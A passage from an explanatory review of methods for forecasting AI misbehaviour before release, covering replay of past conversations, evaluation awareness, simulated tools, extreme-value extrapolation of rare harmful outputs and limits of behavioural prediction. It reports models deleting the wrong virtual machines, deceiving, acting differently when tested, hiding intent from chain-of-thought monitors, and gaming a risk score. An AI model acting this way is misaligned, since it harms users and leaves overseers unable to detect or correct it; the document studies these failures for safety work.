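The error is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If the real rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both score 1.5. For calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, an error of about 21. A developer planning for a million replies would have expected 17 cases and got 352. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 would have given an error of only 3.2.

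The ratio can't be used when a count is zero, so the researchers estimate the rate for K cases in N replies as (K + ½) / (N + 1). Zero cases in 100,000 replies then count as half a case.

Most errors were far smaller than 21, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all the models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 both for replay and for assuming no change, but the worst error from assuming no change was only about 5.

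### Errors from the replay and errors from changed conversations

A replay forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 once they had them. If the rate in that replay differs from the rate in the real conversations, the difference must come from the replay environment, since the conversations are the same. Comparing that replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4 then shows the effect of the change in conversations.

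Suppose the real rate of some misbehaviour is 30 per 100,000. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives an estimate of 10 per 100,000, and replaying the old model's gives 12. The error from the environment lowers the estimate by a factor of 3 (30/10), and the error from changed conversations raises it by a factor of 1.2 (12/10). The two partly cancel, so the final estimate is too low by a factor of 2.5 (30/12).

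The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves real users, a mismatch they have since fixed. That is encouraging, because a developer can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

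Changes in users' conversations could still matter more than this suggests. For many categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from OpenAI changing the model's instructions and other settings after release, so it's hard to tell how much was due to users. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

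A developer can test the environment before release by replaying the old model's conversations through the old model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before it released GPT-5.6 in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a median error of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar faults. But OpenAI had changed the replay so much since April that it could not fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The fifth step, comparing the forecast with the outcome, works only if the developer keeps the method fixed long enough or reruns the old forecasts with the new method.

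### Whether the model recognises a replay

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, forecasts based on its test results will be too optimistic. OpenAI says in a March 2026 post that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Replay should make a model less likely to suspect a test because the user's messages are real. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model guess whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it.

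| Measure | Real conversations | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy guesses "test" | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When the separate copy mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

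The model showed slightly less evaluation awareness in replay than in real use. In a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one of the researchers suggests this may be because models tend to wonder whether they are being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. A replay that doesn't reproduce these accidents gives the model fewer reasons to suspect a test.

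These figures come from a favourable case, since GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate model has to continue a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and a more capable model might detect that those replies don't sound like its own.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other services, and by the time of the replay, those files and services have changed. The developer also can't give the candidate model access to live systems, because it might delete data or leak a secret, which is the kind of behavior the replay is meant to predict.

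OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, using GPT-5.4 as the simulator. They gave it four aids:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command could get the original result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands safely;
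- a database of past commands and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge (also GPT-5.4) a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. If the judge can't tell them apart, it will pick the simulated one about half the time. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four. But the researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might spot the simulation more often. OpenAI later had GPT-5.6 Sol compare its own work with a simulation of it, and it picked the simulation as real 42% of the time.

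The best evidence that these forecasts work for agents comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. Replay suggested that it would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI counts an action as seriously misaligned if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, monitoring showed increases of a similar size. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it cleared three others. Some of the replayed tasks came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on an older model's conversations.

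Replay predicted an improvement for the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 replayed tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work.

The 0.76% comes from a mixture of models, so it doesn't show how often Astra would think about tests in real use. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the improvement, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Williams and colleagues found that replay closely matched real use for GPT-5.2 in chat, but this may not hold for newer models working as agents.

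### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the replay method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in these conversations had agreed to have them published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

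In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found even calculator hacking in GPT-5.1's replies to users in the public WildChat data, at a rate similar to that in real use. An outside evaluator with early access to GPT-5.1 could therefore have discovered the behavior without OpenAI's private data.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar faults rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. The effect varied by category, and Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because a grader that sees only the confident answer has trouble telling that the model is hiding doubts.

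WildChat worked worst for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. In the six categories most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An evaluator can't learn much from such short conversations about an agent that works for hours.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order almost exactly matched that of Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may just be measuring a model's general quality. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured other OpenAI models, and switching to a different OpenAI model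 as judge doesn't rule this out.

### New uses, long interactions and unrecognised misbehaviour

People bring tasks to a more capable model that don't appear in old conversations. If 1% of conversations with a new model are about something nobody asked its predecessor to do, and the model misbehaves in 5% of those, that adds 50 cases per 100,000 conversations, more than the real rate in most of GPT-5.4's categories. Replay would predict none of these cases. Successive GPT-5 models probably attracted fairly similar uses, so the small errors from changed conversations are weak evidence of how large the errors would be after a larger jump in ability. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that replay would work after such a jump.

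Replay also regenerates only one reply, so it can miss small faults that grow as the user and the new model respond to each other. A model that flatters a user slightly in each reply might end up encouraging a delusion by the 50th reply, but in a replay of that reply, the older model wrote the first 49. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but those experiments concerned average rates in chat, which may depend little on the few very long conversations.

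Replay can miss behaviour that is too rare to appear in the sample. More replays help with that, but they don't help if the grader can't recognise the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of this second problem for coding agents. The researchers took examples of serious misbehaviour and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the examples at least 2 on its severity scale, but fewer than half got the 3 they deserved. People at OpenAI mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have seen fewer than half of these examples.

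Comparing forecasts with real conversations doesn't expose this weakness, because the same grader labels both. If a model invents a mathematical argument with an error too subtle for the grader to catch, the grader will miss it both in the replay and after release, so the forecast and the measured rate will match even though both are too low.

The problem may grow as models improve. Many of the categories depend on a chain of thought that reveals what the model intends, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of Astra's apparent improvement in replay could therefore come from the monitor missing misbehaviour it would previously have detected.

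## Extrapolating from small tests to rare behaviours

Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model may answer billions a day. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one answer per million. A test of 1,000 answers has about a 0.1% chance of catching such an answer, but a billion answers will include about 1,000 of them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying past conversations can also miss such rare failures.

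Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast rare failures from tests in which none occur. They measured how close each test query came to causing a failure, then extrapolated from the queries that came closest. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold it is further down.

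### Elicitation probabilities

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get 99 refusals and then a harmful answer. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If a test collects one answer per query, a query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will usually look as safe as one with a probability of zero.

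Harmful requests often have a small chance of eliciting a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

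Elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude between queries, so a few queries often account for most of the risk. If 999 queries each have a one in a billion chance of causing a failure and one query has a 1% chance, nearly all the risk comes from that one. A larger deployment is more likely to include queries riskier than any in the test.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

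- **Worst-query risk:** the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency:** the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk:** the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

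### Extending the upper tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest of many values. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a much shorter record. Under its central theorem, if the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, it must take one of three types of shape. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

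They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, 1% gives −1.53 and 50% gives 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. If the Gumbel assumption is right, then for high enough scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. This is a straight line, so each equal step up in score cuts the share of queries above it by the same factor. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test.

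One query in n exceeds the score at which S is 1/n. Solving for that score and converting it back into a probability gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

Q(n) is the forecast of worst-query risk among n queries. (Jones and colleagues print the first formula with the wrong sign on b.) They expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with the scaling laws for training, where drawing more queries corresponds to training more. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

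### From 1,000 queries to 1,000,000

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. The fitted line passes through both points.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
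| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For a million queries, ln n is 13.82, so ψ is −1.004 and Q is about 0.065. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2, 6.1, 4.1 and 2.7.

With only one answer per test query, the developer would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of seeing a failure. But if the line holds for all the deployed queries, the model will give about 1.3 harmful answers on average, with a roughly 70% chance of at least one. The 1,000 riskiest of the million queries account for about 90% of the expected harm.

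### How accurate the forecasts were

The first tests concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological materials and had a model write 100,000 queries for each. They fitted lines to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which is quick to calculate exactly.

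In the second set of tests, which concerned misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The "queries" were roughly 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to give a model its role.

The researchers compared their method with a simpler one, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve and calculates the likely maximum from the mean and standard deviation. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

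| Forecast | Line through top ten scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The bell curve did badly because it depends mostly on ordinary queries, and a slight mismatch there can produce a huge error in the tail. It also underestimated worst-query risk for misuse 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

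With an error of 1.7, a typical forecast of worst-query risk for misuse was still wrong by a factor of about 50. The researchers also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 are for the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 2,500. A developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts will be off by more than a factor of ten.

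A more realistic experiment counted any answer that contained the key word, and estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Extrapolating to at most 10,000 queries gave an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that assumed deployment would contain nothing worse than the test.

The evidence on misaligned actions is weaker than the average error in Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary gives an average error of 5 percentage points for worst-query risk, compared with 12 for the bell curve, but that average includes questions on which some test prompt had already made the model likely to choose the misaligned answer. Developers most need forecasts for the questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%. On those, the errors were 14 points for worst-query risk and 18 for the bell curve.

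None of these tests came close to the scale of a real deployment. The longest extrapolation to new queries was from 100 to 90,000. Forecasts of aggregate risk went up to 500,000 queries, but the researchers reached that number by reusing queries from the same 100,000. They argue that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by six powers of ten, twice as far as in the worked example.

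### Rare kinds of query

The method assumes that deployed queries come from the same population as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model and users who find new uses for it can both break this assumption. Even when the assumption is true, the forecast can fail if the test is too small to include a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. The test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including the trick. A deployment of a million queries will include it about ten times, causing about nine harmful answers instead of the forecast 1.3.

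Comparing typical queries wouldn't reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) that two populations of queries can be almost identical by two standard overall measures while the risk scores of their worst queries differ by any amount.

The line must also stay straight beyond the test data. The forecast will be too low if the tail is heavier than the line implies, and too high if it is lighter. Schwarzer and Niekum show that using only ten scores also biases the forecast. The top scores in a test tend to be rarer than their ranks suggest, which usually makes forecasts too high even when the true tail is straight. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

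Forecasts from real users' messages were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts underestimated the risk for all eleven models they tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, it was typically too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model, with no consistent trend as models got larger.

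The test was probably too small, which would explain part of the problem. It was less than half the size of the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. Schwarzer and Niekum also extrapolated a similar score for the smallest Qwen model to ten times as many prompts. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, but the average error of their forecasts from 5,000 prompts was close to zero.

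Jones and colleagues' queries may have been unusually easy to extrapolate from, because a model wrote nearly all the queries for each question from the same instructions. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may reflect how harmful the prompts in a dataset are more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, a developer would have to recheck the line for each new source of queries.

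Finally, someone has to specify the behaviour in advance, as with the fine-tuning forecasts. Even for a known danger, the probability that a model outputs one specific sentence doesn't include all the other ways it could give the same information.

### Many answers to the same query

Jones and colleagues mostly used specific sentences because sampling thousands of answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by

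w = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Pernice and Aranguri report savings of up to 30 times from blending a model with a version that rarely refuses. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second model by concentrating sampling on half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

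Better estimates also show how much the chance of a harmful answer depends on a request's wording. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 28%.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded queries to forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts closely matched the results. This was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

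Attackers can also try the same request again and again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in N attempts from the share that succeed in a smaller number n:

share(N) = 1 − (1 − share(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting a curve to how success rates vary between requests. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. The researchers' average error for this tenfold extrapolation was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They warn that the fit holds only for the kind of requests they measured.

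### Making a model easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and fine-tune the model to reduce the error when forecasting the deployment from the test. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely.

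The first attempts on real toxic prompts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The approach needs a deployment-sized set of queries for training, and it can't prepare a model for a kind of query that nobody has collected. The model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

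### Updating the forecast after release

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. The developer would track the highest probability so far, refit the line as queries arrive, and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. In the worked example, the forecast maximum for the first 10,000 queries was 0.2%. If the developer instead found a query with a 5% chance of causing a failure, it could restrict the model before the remaining 990,000 queries arrived.

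Updating would shorten the extrapolation and could reveal changes in what users ask, but Jones and colleagues did not test it. It would also take a lot of compute for behaviours that require many sampled answers per query. It gives a warning only if risk rises gradually. The first user of a trick that works 90% of the time would probably get a harmful answer before the developer had measured anything unusual.

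## Models that behave alike in tests and differently elsewhere

Two models with identical test records can behave differently once users' queries stop resembling the test queries, because the models follow different rules that happened to produce the same outputs on the test. Evaluation awareness is one possible cause, but this can also happen with a model that never detects that it is being tested.

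### What a perfect record of behaviour leaves open

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer could infer about a system's choices in a new environment from a complete record of its behaviour in the old one. The paper treats the system as choosing whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to a world model, which specifies how things affect one another. The system need not contain a separate part that holds this model, as long as its choices fit one.

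Their central assumption, called grounding, is that the system understands its training environment. In symbols,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

where V is everything the observer can measure, P_d gives the real probabilities when the system takes decision d, and P̂_d gives the probabilities in its world model. The observer has also seen the results of every decision and knows what the system is trying to maximise. Real evaluators rarely know this much, so whatever remains uncertain here will usually be uncertain for them too.

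A system is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because that decision would be a mistake under every world model that fits the record. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision except one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

### Two world models that fit the same patients

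In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and patients come in five equally common types. The observer sees only blood pressure and whether the treatment worked, not the patient's type.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
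| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of these patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system chooses treatment 1. The hospital then starts using the system for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. The two world models below both fit the first table exactly but make different predictions for these new patients.

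| Patient type | Model A: treatment 0 | Model A: treatment 1 | Model B: treatment 0 | Model B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

A system with model A would favour treatment 1 by 0.6, and a system with model B would favour treatment 0 by 0.4. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. Their predictions differ for the other three types because nobody has seen those patients at that level. Recording another million patients who aren't given the second drug would not show which model is correct.

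### When an observer can rule out a decision

The main theorem covers environments that fix some variable at a known value z, as the second drug does. Utility, Y, runs from 0 to 1, and c is whatever the system can see when it decides. The theorem uses three quantities for each decision d:

- m(d) = E_d[Y | c, z], the average utility in cases with both c and z
- s(d) = P_d(c, z), the share of cases with both
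- u(d) = 1 − P_d(z), the share of cases in which the variable had some other value

The lowest expected utility that d could have, given the record, is

low(d) = m(d) s(d) / (s(d) + u(d))

and the highest that a rival decision d* could have is

high(d*) = (m(d*) s(d*) + u(d*)) / (s(d*) + u(d*))

The observer can rule out d* if and only if low(d) is greater than high(d*) for some other decision d. Nobody knows how the cases counted in u would have turned out at z, so the formula for low(d) assumes that they would all have gone as badly as possible, and the formula for high(d*) assumes that they would all have gone as well as possible.

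The medical system sees nothing before it decides, so both denominators equal 1. Treatment 1 works for the 40% of patients already at level 1, so low(1) is 0.4. Treatment 0 works for half of those patients and might work for the other 60% of patients, so high(0) is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since 0.4 is less than 0.8, the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The observer can't rule out treatment 1 either, because low(0) is 0.2 and high(1) is 1.0.

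The condition is simpler when the system sees nothing in advance and its decisions don't affect the variable. Suppose a share q of past cases had the value z, and d did better than d* by g in those cases. The observer can then rule out d* if

q(1 + g) > 1

In the example, g is 0.5, so more than two thirds of patients would have needed to be at level 1 already. If q is a half or less, no result could be decisive, because g can't exceed 1.

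Observations from several environments narrow the range, for example when researchers have already fixed some of the variables that the new environment will fix. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. Knowing how common each level has become helps only a little. For older patients, 90% of whom are at level 1, Bellot and colleagues calculate that the system's preference for treatment 1 could still be as low as −0.55, and they find no useful upper limit.

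The limits also widen if the assumptions hold only approximately. With perfect grounding, the preference for treatment 1 could be as low as −0.4. If the probabilities in the world model can be off by up to 0.1, the lower limit falls to −0.55. If the system instead pursues a substitute for health that agrees with actual health in at least 90% of successful cases, the lower limit falls to −0.64. If nobody knows how the substitute relates to health, the record gives no information about the choice.

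Behaviour reveals even less about whether a system's world model represents a decision as fair. One definition of fairness compares a person's expected outcome with what it would have been if the person had belonged to a different group. Suppose 70% of one group get a good result. A world model that fits the data could put the figure anywhere from 0% to 100% if the same people had belonged to the other group. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether the system "intends" to be fair in this sense.

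These worst-case results count every world model that fits the record, however strange. A forecaster who only needs a probability could use medical knowledge to judge that model A is more plausible than model B. Bellot and colleagues show that even a mild assumption about what affects what can narrow the range.

It would be more direct to run the system on invented records of patients who take both drugs and see which treatment it picks. This would answer the hospital's question for that environment, assuming the system responds to invented records as it would to real ones. The theorem matters for environments that nobody has thought to try. For those, an evaluator could still look inside the system for evidence of which world model it has.

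### 270 networks and two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation on a small scale. They trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. The networks had one to three layers and at most about 153,000 parameters. Two different rules gave the right answer for every training string:

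- **Counting:** the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Nesting:** in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

A network can judge whether a string of brackets is balanced by counting whether it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, or by checking whether the brackets nest correctly. The string `(())` satisfies both rules and `))` satisfies neither. The researchers left out of training strings such as `)(`, which has one bracket of each kind but in the wrong order. They then tested each network on 1,000 such strings, which a network that counts will accept and one that checks nesting will reject.

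Every network scored at least 99% on new strings of the familiar kinds, but on the unfamiliar ones the networks ranged from accepting all to rejecting all. Sixty-six networks accepted every one, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples could shift the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

Another 18 networks rejected any string that began with a closing bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar inputs. Even an evaluator who had thought of both intended rules would not have predicted this behaviour from the ordinary tests.

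### Reading the rule from attention

A transformer's attention heads determine how much each position in the text draws on every earlier position. Li and colleagues examined the attention from the marker at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. They looked for heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all others.

The researchers called a head "hierarchical" if a cut-off on its weights separated violations of the nesting rule from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. A head that consistently gave violations less weight also counted. For example, the familiar string `()))` breaks the rule at its third and fourth brackets. If a head gives the four brackets weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.3 separates the violations from the rest.

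They then predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head, so the prediction missed them. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

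The researchers also compared this test with a baseline that used only the training settings: the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). A third method used simple statistics about attention, such as the largest attention weight. The table gives the AUROC for identifying networks that followed the nesting rule.

| Method | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with new settings |
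|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing a network's training settings was more useful than looking inside it when the forecaster had already run similar networks on unfamiliar strings. The internal signs helped when the settings were new. A company that trains one flagship model with a new method is closer to having new settings, but it won't have dozens of comparable networks on which to check that the signs work.

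A second experiment trained 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, to turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model could wrongly move the first auxiliary verb ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?") or correctly move the main one ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"). The training sentences fitted both rules. The presence of an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary distinguished models that used the correct rule from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.76.

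Knowing whether a model had that head only slightly improved predictions of which rule it would use on unfamiliar sentences. Of the 59 models with the head, 76% used the correct rule. Since 85% of the models that used the correct rule had the head, about two thirds of all 79 models used the correct rule. Predicting the correct rule for every model would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, and predicting it only for models with the head would have been right about 72% of the time.

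### A sign that is not the cause

Li and colleagues next tested whether the hierarchical heads produced the nesting behaviour. They removed the attention patterns in the bracket networks by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions.

The effect depended on the type of head. Some heads always attended more to violations. Networks with these heads rejected fewer badly nested strings after the change, so the heads had been helping the networks apply the nesting rule. Other heads attended more to either violations or non-violations, depending on the last bracket. Networks with these heads rejected more badly nested strings after the change, so the heads had been making the networks less likely to apply the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that the networks would follow it.

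This surprising result appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. A forecaster would have only their behaviour on familiar strings, and a quarter of the switching heads behaved differently on the two sets. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing either type usually weakened the nesting rule.

The question-forming models are a simpler example. Removing the attention patterns that predicted the correct rule changed the models' accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The patterns may have been a by-product of learning the rule, or other parts of the network may have compensated for their loss. Either way, they had some predictive value even though removing them had almost no effect. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that red hair is associated with a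 different response to painkillers, but dyeing someone's hair would not change the dose they need.

Causal tests on familiar inputs can also mislead. Removing attention patterns from the bracket networks lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the attention heads didn't matter.

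### Predicting correct answers from known mechanisms

Causes seem more important in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). Huang, Tao and colleagues started from mechanisms that earlier research had found in language models, and predicted whether a model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly after they changed how they presented a task.

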